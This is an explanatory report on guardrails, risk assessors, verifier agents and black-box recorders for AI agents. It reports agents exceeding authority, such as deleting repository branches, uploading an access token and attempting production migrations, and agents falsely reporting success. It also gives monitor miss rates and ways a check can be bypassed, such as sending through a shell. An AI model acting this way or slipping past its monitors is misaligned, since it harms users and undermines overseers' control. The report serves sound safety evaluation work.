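# Verifier agents, risk assessors, guardrails and black-box recorders: what they can show about the trustworthiness of AI agents

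## Agents, the four added components, and what "trustworthy" means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a database, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Each tool call is a request to act outside the model, and it passes through ordinary software that can block, change or log it before it is carried out.

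Agents sometimes do things their users did not want. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of such cases for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples: the agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations on a live production database.

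Developers can train a better model, or they can leave the model unchanged and attach a separate component that monitors, limits, records or explains what the agent does. Such a component can be called a Responsible AI plugin, and this report covers four kinds. A risk assessor estimates during a run how dangerous the next action or the whole run is. A guardrail checks an input, output or tool call and can allow, change or block it. A verifier agent uses a model to check another agent's plan, action or result against a stated requirement. A black-box recorder, or flight recorder, keeps a protected record of the run for later investigation.

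### The agent loop, and where the components sit

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its customer records and outgoing mail. An employee asks it to tell a customer when their late order will arrive. The model turns this goal into a plan, which is to find the order, find the date and write to the customer. It then issues a tool call, in this case a database query, and the database returns a result containing the customer's name, address, payment details and new delivery date. The model reads that result before choosing its next step, which is to draft the email. It sends the email with another tool call. The mail server returns a confirmation, and the agent reports that it has finished. The trace is the ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls, results and approvals.

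*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) divides each turn of the loop more finely. The agent observes its environment, retrieves relevant memory, proposes an action, submits it for validation, executes it and updates its memory. Most checks take place between proposal and execution. Xu also suggests checking more when the stakes are higher, so a read-only query gets little scrutiny, while an irreversible step requires extra verification or a human's confirmation. In the example, the database query changes nothing, but a sent email can't reliably be recalled.

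That rule of thumb can fail because actions that are each permitted can be harmful in combination. The company permits the agent to read records and to send mail, but not to mail one customer's record to another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the general point that a series of individually permitted tool calls can add up to an outcome that nobody would permit.

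Before the email goes out, a risk assessor could score the proposed call, giving a low score to a delivery date going to the address on file and a high score to payment details going anywhere. A guardrail might delete a card number from the draft or refuse any recipient whose address is not on the order. An adaptive guardrail changes its rules or thresholds with context or experience, for example by becoming stricter after the agent has opened an attachment from a stranger. A verifier agent can compare the draft with the order record before the email is sent and inspect the sent message afterward. The recorder runs throughout and can log the agent's steps and the other components' verdicts. A tamper-evident recorder lets an investigator detect later changes to the record, though it may not prevent them. A common technique is the hash chain, which ties each entry mathematically to the one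 before it.

Commercial agent software already has places to attach these parts. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for programmers, distinguishes automatic checks from human review, in which the run pauses until a person or a policy approves or rejects a sensitive action. In OpenAI's developer kit, checks on a tool can run before and after each call. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes one checkpoint that runs before a tool call and can block it, and another that runs after the call succeeds.

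In working products, the four roles overlap. Claude Code's auto mode sends riskier tool calls to a single classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and judges how dangerous the action is and whether the user authorized it. It is therefore both a risk assessor and a guardrail, and one could fairly call it a verifier too, since it compares an action with a requirement. A separate probe scans what tools return and adds a warning when the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over. Anthropic made this arrangement the default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026, while conceding in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it "does not eliminate risk".

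The research literature also uses these names inconsistently. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), whose plugin architecture includes several of these components, classes guardrails as a type of monitoring. The "risk verifier" in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) points out the dangers of a proposed action, and the agent tries again until the verifier accepts or the attempts run out. That verifier runs on the same underlying model as the agent, which makes it easy to build. But Zhu and Cai warn that a critic does not provide an external check if it sees the same misleading context as the agent, and that concern could apply here. It is therefore safer to judge a component by what it reads and what it can stop than by its label.

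### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. An employee can trust the email agent completely even while it sends out wrong dates. Trust usually takes the form "A trusts B to do X", so an agent might deserve trust to look up a delivery date but not to decide on a refund. An agent's trustworthiness is the degree to which it will behave as required.

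Trust is much easier to measure than trustworthiness, and it is poor evidence of it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the philosopher Onora O'Neill cited a British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. She objected that such figures give nobody a reason to trust a particular doctor. Similarly, Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. Most of the commands they approved were probably harmless, but the approval rate cannot establish that.

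*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. People over-trust a system when they believe it is more trustworthy than it is, and under-trust it when they believe it is less so. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) links over-trust with misuse and under-trust with disuse. It also holds that trust is warranted only if a change in the system's trustworthiness would change how much people trust it. The trust inspired by a "protected by guardrails" badge is therefore unwarranted if the badge reassures employees equally well however many bad emails go out. Safety alone does not ensure appropriate trust. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), people blindly accept or completely reject even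 a perfectly safe system if nobody involved understands it.

Adding a guardrail also raises the question of what has become trustworthy. If the guardrail catches every misaddressed email, the company's mail operation is safer, but the agent still misaddresses as many emails as before. Zhu and Cai address this by studying the whole configured system: the model, the "harness" (the surrounding software that holds its instructions, tools, permissions and checks), the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates authority. A good result for one such system may not hold with a new model or wider permissions. Similarly, in the philosophy of trust between people, monitoring and constraining someone beyond a certain point means trusting them less. For agents that may be perfectly acceptable, since close checking leaves less to take on trust.

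### Four claims a component might support

A vendor who says a component makes an agent "trustworthy" could mean any of four things: that a particular action followed a stated rule, that a particular result is correct, that the agent will behave well in future, or that people can hold someone responsible afterwards. Evidence for one of these claims may provide almost no support for another.

The narrowest question is whether an action met a stated rule, and software can sometimes settle it outright, for example by checking whether the recipient's address matches the order. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with simulated airline and retail agents, used a script to search the logs for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, and using identifiers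 that the agent had made up.

Proof that a check ran is weaker than proof that the action complied. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that runs a guardrail in a hardware-isolated environment, which signs a statement identifying the code it ran. A user can then confirm that a given response passed through the advertised guardrail. The system detected every case of tampering in their simulations, but the content-safety guardrail inside it detected only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test data. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

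An email can follow every rule the company wrote and still give the wrong date, so showing that it is correct requires different evidence. In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Koch (2026) distinguishes whether an action is eligible to run, whether it ran, whether someone observed the outcome, and whether the outcome is acceptable. The mail server's confirmation shows that the email was sent, but checking the date requires comparing it with the courier's schedule. Koch proposes that engineers decide in advance which properties each source of evidence may establish, so that a passing software test, for instance, can never count as proof of human approval. Under his proposal, if two sources conflict over the same claim, a pass does not cancel a failure. He does not claim to have shown that this design works better in production.

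Showing how an agent will behave in the future is harder still. O'Neill argued that examples of trustworthy or untrustworthy conduct cannot, even in principle, show that someone is generally one or the other. Repeated trials help, but the standard is demanding. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run and its errors are independent, its chance of succeeding *k* times in a row is *p* to the power *k*, so an agent that gets 95% of emails right has only a 36% chance of getting twenty in a row right. The actual chance could be lower, since changing external conditions can make an agent less reliable, as Zhu and Cai note.

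To assign responsibility after the fact, the company has to know who set the goal, who approved the email, which rules were in force and what the agent actually sent. A recorder could supply all of this for an agent that behaved terribly and fail to supply it for one that behaved well. Koch gives the case of an authentic, signed approval that covers an earlier version of the work, which in the example would mean a manager approved a draft that the agent later rewrote. O'Neill similarly concluded that, in auditing, the evidence useful for holding people to account may differ from the evidence useful for deciding whether to trust them.

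### Error rates and safe success

Two rates measure how well a check tells dangerous actions from harmless ones. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. The safe success rate measures the agent and its checks together, as the share of tasks completed correctly without breaking any stated rule. Sah and colleagues compute it by scoring each task 1 if the final state of the database matches the right answer and the run contained no violation, and 0 otherwise, then averaging over all tasks.

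The counts below are invented. The email agent handles 1,000 requests and proposes one email for each. Fifty of the emails are dangerous, and each of those breaks a stated rule. The other 950 break none. When the check blocks an email, the agent gives up on that request.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous emails sent (of 50) | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless emails blocked (of 950) | 0 | 19 |
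| Requests completed correctly, no rule broken | 816 | 800 |
| Requests completed correctly, a rule broken | 40 | 4 |
| Requests not completed correctly | 144 | 196 |

The check misses 5 of the 50 dangerous emails, a false-negative rate of 10%, and wrongly blocks 19 of the other 950, a false-positive rate of 2%. But the safe success rate fell from 81.6% to 80%, because blocking a bad email does not produce a good one. To raise that rate, the agent has to find a permitted way to finish the job after a block. The measure also counts an email as a safe success if it does harm that the rules do not forbid.

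The share of mistaken blocks also depends on how rare dangerous emails are. Of the 64 emails the check blocked, 19 (about three in ten) were harmless. If only 5 emails in 1,000 were dangerous and both error rates stayed the same, about four in five blocks would be mistakes, and employees might well start to ignore the blocks.

Lowering one of the two error rates usually raises the other. In the evaluation that Anthropic published with auto mode, a fast first filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. Adding a second, more careful stage cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the false-negative rate to 17%. The 17% is a rough estimate because the set held only 52 actions. A false-negative rate also depends on which dangerous actions are tested, so it means little without a description of them. On 1,000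 artificial attempts to leak data, the same two-stage system missed 5.7%.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these components comes in six kinds, and Zhu and Cai advise judging each against the particular claim it is supposed to support. A design proposal can show that someone has worked out how the parts might fit together, but not how often they work. Theory can prove what a check can or cannot guarantee under stated assumptions, which a real agent may not meet. Controlled experiments are the best way to find out whether a component causes a change, because researchers can run the same tasks with and without it, but a simulated shop is in some ways more forgiving than a live one. Measurements from deployed products cover real work, but the company selling the product often makes them, and they miss dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Incident investigations can establish in detail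 how one failure happened, but not how common such failures are. Surveys of organizations record what people report doing, which may differ from what they do. Results from before 2025 also describe systems that developers have since replaced. The research base is also thin. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe agent behavior, and graded nine principal claims with GRADE, a scale that medical researchers use for certainty of evidence. Seven received the lowest grade, each resting on one or two studies in narrow domains.

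## Design proposals: the Responsible AI plugin architecture and what followed

The plugin idea came from software architects at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and its parts predate ChatGPT. The group collected design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems in building software. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022) sets out the benefits and drawbacks of such patterns for AI systems in general. One is the "ethical black box", a recorder that Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed for robots. It helps with accountability but can harm privacy. A "continuous ethical validator" monitors a deployed system and raises an alert when developers should rebuild it. Amazon already sold something similar, according to *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022). A "multi-model decision-maker" uses several models instead of one, which takes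 more work and skill to build. By early 2023 the collection held 63 patterns, but *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023) counts only 22 as features of the product itself. The rest concern how organizations govern and develop AI.

In *Building the Future of Responsible AI* (2023, later retitled *Towards Responsible Generative AI*), Lu, Zhu and colleagues adapted some of these patterns to language-model agents. They reviewed 57 studies, drew on two agent projects of their own, and arranged the parts they found into a reference architecture, a template for designing particular agents. The template covers prompts, memory, planning and execution, and adds a set of "Responsible AI plugins" that can apply to any of them. One reason for the plugins was that an agent's owner, the model's supplier and the suppliers of its tools, among others, may share responsibility for the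 agent's action, and nobody can divide that responsibility fairly without a record of what each part did.

### What each plugin takes in and puts out

The continuous risk assessor uses risk metrics and the agent's current activity to assess risk. In Lu and colleagues' example, it reads a user's prompt, estimates the risk of the goal behind it, and may rewrite or reject the prompt. An assessor that can do this is also a guardrail. The architecture doesn't specify which metrics to use or how much risk is too much, and these are the hard parts of building an assessor.

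Guardrails sit between the language model and everything around it, and the architecture has six kinds. Input guardrails check the user's prompt, and output guardrails check the model's answer. Retrieval guardrails check the documents the agent fetches, execution guardrails check the tools it calls, and intermediate guardrails check the steps in between. Multimodal guardrails extend the checking to images, audio and video. A companion paper, *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a guardrail that strips personal information from a prompt before the model sees it. It also calls for guardrails that learn during operation but doesn't explain how they would do so. *Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, 2024) notes that guardrails can use a knowledge base, a small specialized model or another large model to do the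 checking.

The black-box recorder takes in the inputs, outputs and intermediate data of every component and produces a log that the parties can consult to establish who was accountable. Lu wants each entry to include a time and location, and suggests a blockchain as one way to stop anyone from altering the log. Lu leaves the designer to decide what to record and where to store it.

The explainer uses the agent's intermediate steps and results to describe what the agent can and cannot do and why it produced a given output. In their companion paper, Lu and colleagues contrast an agent that "thinks aloud" with one that "thinks silently". Disclosing the steps can build users' trust, but it may expose private data or prompts that a company considers trade secrets. Lu and colleagues also concede that explanations are hard to verify. This is a serious weakness in a component meant to build trust,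 because a fluent but false explanation would increase trust in an agent without making it more trustworthy.

The two registries record the agent's components. One holds an AI bill of materials, roughly an ingredients list for software. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) specifies that it should give each component's name, version, supplier, author, dependencies and timestamp. Before calling an outside tool, the agent can look up the tool's provenance and refuse to run it if the provenance is questionable. The list needs frequent updating, which takes more work as the system becomes more complex. The other, the co-versioning registry, records which versions of the models and their fine-tuned variants belong together. If the company's email agent began giving wrong delivery dates on a Tuesday, this registry could show whether somebody had switched the model on Monday.

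### How the second opinion became a verifier

The 2023 architecture lets a second model check the first in three places. During planning, an agent can use "cross-reflection", in which another agent or model comments on its plan and the first agent revises it. When choosing models, a developer can use N-version programming. In conventional software this means writing the same program several times independently and comparing the results, and here it means basing the agent's reasoning on several versions of a model. Finally, the plugins include a verifier, either a human or an AI, that can check intermediate as well as final outputs.

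In cross-reflection, a commenter gives advice, but the pattern doesn't require the agent to follow it. N-version programming can expose disagreement, but several models may give the same wrong date. Only the verifier starts with a requirement to check against. Lu and colleagues warn that an agent's output can be difficult to check directly and recommend verifying it step by step.

The group then compared human, AI and hybrid verifiers in *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). People may give more accurate verdicts, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes biased. An AI verifier is limited by the quality of the knowledge it draws on and may be unable to explain its decisions. A hybrid can outperform either one alone but is more complex. The companion paper makes the verifier one of seven main design decisions and recommends it where accuracy and trustworthiness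 are critical. Where cost matters more, it suggests that automatic answers with periodic checks might be enough.

Designs still did not consistently include a verifier. The *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024), which describes 18 patterns, again treats checking during planning as reflection and adds an "agent evaluator" that tests an agent before release. By August 2026, however, the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) described verifier or critic modules as a recurring pattern.

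*VReAct* (2026) takes the separation furthest. The controlling software enforces the verifier's verdict, so the agent cannot proceed past a rejection. Each verifier checks work at only one level of the specification, which should make it easier to tell where a fault arose. Some verifiers are "gates", meaning fixed program logic such as a text pattern or a software test. A gate costs nothing per use and always gives the same verdict on the same input, but it passes any error that its rule does not cover. For example, a gate that only requires delivery emails to contain a date will always pass an email with the wrong date.

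### An evaluation by mapping

Lu and colleagues evaluated their architecture by comparing it with two existing agent systems, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT. MetaGPT divides a software project among agents with different roles, such as engineer. HuggingGPT uses a language model to choose and coordinate other AI models from Hugging Face, an online repository. The researchers read the published papers and documents for both systems and looked for a counterpart to each part of their architecture.

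| Plugin | MetaGPT | HuggingGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Constraints that each role must follow | None |
| Black-box recorder | None | Workflow logs |
| Explainer | Display of the agents' thoughts and outputs | Summary of the logs for the user |
| Risk assessor, verifier and both registries | Not compared | Not compared |

They concluded that the architecture was "complete and usable" because both systems fitted into it. This is reasonable evidence that the template has a place for the main parts of an agent, but weaker evidence for the plugins, because four of the seven appeared in neither system. The researchers acknowledge that the evaluation missed some patterns for this reason. HuggingGPT was also one of the sources for the architecture (they cite it as an example of one of the planning patterns), so its parts could be expected to fit.

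The matches are also somewhat generous. MetaGPT lists constraints as an attribute of each role, alongside its name and goal. They look more like instructions to the model, which it could ignore, than a separate check that enforces them. If so, neither system had a guardrail that could block a tool call.

Even a perfect match would not show that a plugin works. HuggingGPT would still count as having a recorder if its logs lost half their entries, and MetaGPT as having guardrails if its agents broke their constraints every day. Showing that a plugin has an effect would require a controlled experiment, and the mapping exercise involved no runs.

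The group evaluated the 2024 companion architecture in a similar way, against CSIRO's own chatbot, which helps scientists assess the risks of their AI projects. A recorder captured every conversation, and a human expert acted as verifier by reviewing and editing the answers. The supply-chain registry was still under construction. The test was easy to pass because the group was fitting its own design to its own product, but it shows that two of the components were in use.

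### Audit questions, monitors and controls

CSIRO next turned the plugins into questions that an auditor could ask. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) gathered 382 questions from five existing frameworks, including those of the US standards agency NIST and of Microsoft, and condensed and revised them into 245. For agents, they chose 13 questions covering five plugins: the risk assessor, recorder, explainer, multimodal guardrails and bill-of-materials registry. None of the 13 covers the verifier or the co-versioning registry. An auditor would ask, for instance, whether the agent logs interactions, records every decision, and shares the records with stakeholders when required.

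Most of the bank's questions take a yes or no answer, which Lee and colleagues themselves warn can foster a "checkbox mentality". None of the 13 plugin questions asks for an error rate. One asks whether the agent monitors and controls adversarial inputs and harmful outputs. A developer could answer yes whether the guardrail misses 1% of them or half.

Adding up the answers also gives every question equal weight, whatever its importance. To illustrate how a company might check its compliance with the EU AI Act, Lee and colleagues map the act's requirements for high-risk systems to 21 questions worth one point each. A score of 21 means full compliance, and users choose the score below which a system counts as non-compliant. A system that keeps no records loses as much as one that lacks user instructions. The researchers do recommend asking for evidence as well as answers. In a project with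 28 companies, they added measures such as the number of incidents reported to outsiders, although a low number could mean few incidents or poor reporting. They had not yet extended this approach to the whole question bank.

Two other designs from 2025 combine similar parts, though neither cites the CSIRO architecture. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system in which a team of agents monitors a language-model application. A user first describes what the application is for. One agent uses the description to fill in a questionnaire, another derives a list of likely risks from the answers, and a person can correct both. After deployment, a risk detector checks the prompts and responses, while a "drift monitor" looks for prompts unrelated to the application's purpose. If either finds a problem, an incident-reporting agent notifies the user. The system thus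 tailors a risk assessor and an alarm to one application without retraining its model.

Unlike the mapping exercises, the IBM work includes some measurements. On artificial prompts about software development, the best drift monitor classified 86% correctly. A version using a fixed set of examples classified 66% correctly, and a model with no examples accepted every prompt as relevant. The team also tested the whole workflow on ten recorded runs of a customer-complaints application, using a language model to compare each run with a human-prepared reference. The workflow scored 92% for a single attempt and 87% for succeeding three times in a row. If failures were independent, the second figure would be about 78%, so the failures probably clustered in a few difficult cases. With only ten runs, none of these figures is precise.

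The workflow test measured whether GAF-Guard's agents did their own jobs consistently, not whether the application they were monitoring caused less harm. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that the system is not guaranteed to find every risk, does not yet assess how severe a risk is, and has no dedicated monitors to check that other safeguards are working.

Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework is a method for deciding which safeguards an agent needs. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) starts from the agent's components, its design, and what it can do on its own, such as running code or making payments. The paper's draft register links 46 risks to 88 controls at three levels of importance. The most basic level includes logging all of the model's inputs and outputs and requiring human confirmation before an irreversible tool action.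 The middle level includes automatic alerts when behavior drifts, and logging every change to the agent's memory is a "best practice" for high-risk systems.

An organization scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then sets a minimum for each. Only risks that reach both minimums require explicit treatment. For an imaginary research agent, Khoo and colleagues start with 38 applicable risks, keep ten, and arrive at 17 controls. This saves a lot of work, but the result depends heavily on the minimums. In this example they are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 3 would not require explicit treatment. A second example, a coding agent, is listed with 48 applicable risks, although the register contains only 46. Khoo and colleagues report no empirical evaluation yet. They expect considerable risk to remain after an organization adopts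 the controls, partly because a guardrail trained on past attacks may miss new ones and partly because combining capabilities can create new risks.

### The case for add-ons, and what they cannot see

The practical case for add-ons is strong. Most companies rent their models. Lu and colleagues observe in their taxonomy that such a company has few ways to ensure that the model behaves responsibly, and that training its own takes a lot of money, time and expertise. An add-on needs no retraining. A company can write one policy, such as "no payment details in outgoing mail", and apply it to every agent that sends mail, whatever model it uses. It can also replace a bad guardrail without changing the agent.

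It is less clear how long this advantage will last. In their companion paper, Lu and colleagues expected models to absorb the software around them over the following decade, including most of the monitoring components. Yet their design for a future system built on one very large model still placed a continuous risk assessor outside it. This is a sensible choice because a check inside the model may fail for the same reason the model does.

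The main objection is that an add-on can only assess the data it receives. GAF-Guard's monitors check prompts and responses. If the email agent deleted a customer's record and then wrote a polite reply about the delivery date, monitors of that kind would miss the deletion. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that tool-using agents need checks on the state of the run, the details of each tool call and its later effects. One system it covers, Agent-Sentry, traces whether an untrusted source influenced a sensitive part of a call. This could show whether the email agent took a recipient's address from the order record or from a stranger's message, even if the address itself looks ordinary.

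A verifier that sees the whole log can still miss an event that nobody logged. *MemGuard* (2026) uses a verifier to decide which of an agent's past runs contain lessons worth keeping, and instructs it to judge only from logged evidence and never to infer success from the agent's confidence. That is a sensible defense against an agent that wrongly reports success, but it doesn't help when the log is incomplete. If the courier changes the delivery date after the agent has queried the database, the email will be wrong even though the log is consistent.

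Designers can let the component see more, but a monitor that reads customer records creates another place from which they can leak. A component that relies on details of one agent's work is also harder to reuse for another. A filter that reads only text can be attached to almost any agent, while a check on whether a refund is allowed has to be built for a particular company's refund tool and rules.

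## Theory: what a runtime check can guarantee

A runtime check on a company's email agent cannot enforce every requirement, even if it receives every tool call before the call runs, never misreads one and can always stop the agent. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which requirements such a check cannot enforce. He studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule.

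### What stopping a run can achieve

Such a monitor has a record of the steps the program has taken and the one it is about to take, but no information about later steps or about what the program would have done with different data. Schneider showed that the monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and no later step can undo the violation. Formally, a rule *P* is a safety property if every run σ that violates *P* has a finite opening segment σ′ such that every continuation of σ′ also violates *P*.

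A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as "the customer eventually receives a reply". However long the agent delays, it might still reply at the next step, so no unfinished run has definitely broken the rule. Halting the agent would only prevent the reply.

Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be undone. But the monitor can't enforce "reply within an hour", since time keeps passing after it halts the agent. It can enforce "reply within 20 tool calls" by halting the agent before it reaches the limit, although the customer then never gets a reply.

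Many useful rules for agents are safety properties. One is "no external email after reading customer data without approval". Schneider's first example is almost the same rule, a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce it with an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them as events occur. With approval included, three states are enough:

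| Current state | Agent reads customer data | Person approves an email | Agent tries to send an external email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (start) | Go to Restricted | Stay in Clear | Allow, stay in Clear |
| Restricted | Stay in Restricted | Go to Approved | Stop the run |
| Approved | Go to Restricted | Stay in Approved | Allow, go to Restricted |

When the agent looks up a late order, the automaton moves from Clear to Restricted. If the agent then tries to email the customer, the monitor stops the run. If a manager approves the email first, the automaton moves to Approved, lets one email through and returns to Restricted. The monitor only has to store the current state, no matter how long the run is.

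Whoever draws up the table has to make some decisions that the English sentence leaves open. In this table, an approval covers one email, and reading more customer data cancels the approval. A company that wanted approvals to last all day would need a different automaton.

Schneider also showed that several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once. A monitor can also enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, although this blocks some acceptable runs, and the strictest rule blocks every run. Protection against leaks depends on this kind of substitution. "Emails reveal nothing about customer records" is not a safety property, because whether a message reveals something depends on what the agent would have written if the records had been different, which no single run can show. The automaton above enforces a cruder rule instead, so it would stop an unapproved thank-you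 note to a supplier as well as a leaked address.

In practice, the guarantee holds only if the agent cannot tamper with the monitor and the monitor receives every relevant step. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. If the company's automaton counts only calls to the email tool, the guarantee does not cover messages the agent sends through a shell.

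### What changing or inserting actions adds

*Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) describes monitors, called edit automata, that can suppress an action or insert one of their own as well as stop a run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever takes effect obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the effect of any run that already obeys. The paper proves that edit automata can meet both requirements for every safety property that a stopping monitor can enforce, and for some other rules.

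One example is a rule that a program must eventually perform an audit if it takes any action. A monitor that can only stop a run would have to halt the program at its first action, before it could perform the audit. An edit automaton can instead signal that each action was accepted while holding it back. Once the program performs the audit, the automaton releases the audit and the held actions together. If the program never performs the audit, none of the held actions takes effect. Databases use a similar method to ensure that a transaction happens completely or not at all.

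This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its opening segments satisfy it, so a compliant run keeps returning to points where the property holds. Some liveness properties are not renewal properties. Suppose an agent must eventually close every customer ticket it opens, and it always opens a new ticket before closing the previous one. It eventually closes every ticket, but one is always open, so a monitor that holds the agent's work until no tickets are open would hold it forever.

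A monitor that holds actions back must also be able to do so without the delay causing harm. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a case where this fails, because a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the answer and then decide to unsend it. It also can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have. Holding a draft until a manager approves it is much easier, because the agent doesn't need the customer's answer to finish the job. But if the monitor tells the agent that the email has been sent while still holding it, the agent may pass that false information on to the employee.

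Guardrails for agents often simply return an error and let the agent try another action. According to Schneider, adding this option to a monitor that can halt the agent does not let it enforce any more rules. It may well help the agent finish the task, but experiments are needed to show how often.

A monitor that inserts actions can also satisfy a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. Suppose the rule is "reply within 20 tool calls". If the agent has not replied after 19, the monitor could send the customer a standard holding message. Every run would then obey the rule, but a customer who asked when an order would arrive might learn only that the company had received the question.

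### The gap between the rule and the intention

A proof about a monitor applies to the rule as written. If the rule is wrong, the proof can be valid and the agent still unsafe. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field because a checker using the wrong formula can report no violations in a dangerous plan. Their main evidence is a benchmark on which two language models' translations were semantically correct between 24.8% and 34.2% of the time.

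The benchmark *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can translate English descriptions of tasks into PDDL, a formal language for stating which objects exist, how they are arranged at the start and what the goal is. A conventional planning program can then search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. To mark an answer, the researchers turned it and the reference solution into graphs, added facts that the goal implied but did not state, and checked whether the two graphs matched, ignoring object names.

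OpenAI's GPT-4o produced PDDL that a parser could read in 96.1% of cases and the planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right problem. The best fine-tuned model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%. For most of GPT-4o's answers, the planner would have found a valid plan for the wrong task, and a test that checked only whether planning succeeded would have missed the mistake.

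These figures are out of date and need careful interpretation. Many of the errors came from models adding object types to domains that had none, and accuracy rose substantially when Zuo and colleagues ignored such types. The tasks were also toy planning problems, so the figures don't provide an error rate for translating a refund policy into a guardrail.

Later results vary widely. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, on a sample of the same benchmark. After up to two rounds of repair, 26.7% of its translations were semantically correct, or 41.7% if the prompt included a worked example. On similar domains from another benchmark, 84.2% were correct without the worked example and 71.4% with it. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that current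 models routinely translate informal goals for testing video games with high correctness, though subtle errors remain.

Rosa and colleagues also tested whether automatic checks could pick out bad translations. Their system accepted a translation only if it parsed, fitted the domain, produced a valid plan and satisfied a language-model critic. In the runs with a worked example, 20% of the translations passed every check but did not match the reference. The researchers also inspected 24 outputs from their classical and more complex planning problems by hand. The critic had accepted 3 of the 7 that misrepresented the task and rejected 8 of the 17 that were faithful. The sample is very small, but it gives little reason to rely on the critic alone. With stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the general pattern was the same: translations were often accepted but reconstructed the intended problem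 less reliably.

### What proofs before the run can establish

Schneider's monitor can only check one run as it unfolds. A program that analyzes the agent's workflow in advance can check every possible run, if somebody has written the workflow down. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built with four common software frameworks. These frameworks often represent an agent as a graph, with a node for each step (a model call, a tool, a human approval) and arrows for the permitted transitions. Agentproof extracts the graph automatically and searches it for defects.

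One defect is a dead end. In the paper's example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them, so the drafts are never sent. A guardrail would be unlikely to detect this, since the agent never attempts a forbidden action, but the missing arrow is easy to find in the graph. Agentproof can also check whether human approval always comes before a sensitive tool. It deletes all the human-approval nodes and looks for a remaining path from the start to the tool. If it finds one, the agent could reach the tool without a person's approval.

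To check rules about order, Agentproof combines the graph with an automaton like the one above and searches pairs of workflow steps and automaton states. If the email agent's workflow has ten steps and the automaton has three states, there are at most 30 pairs. If the search never reaches "send external email" in the Restricted state, no path through the workflow can break the rule, including paths that no test has exercised. The checks took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

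Xavier and colleagues tested the system on 18 workflows they had built themselves. It found structural defects in 27% of them, and 55% failed a rule requiring human approval. The researchers present these figures as a test of the tool, not an estimate of how common such defects are in real products. The proof depends on the extracted graph being accurate and staying the same during the run, and it doesn't cover what the model writes.

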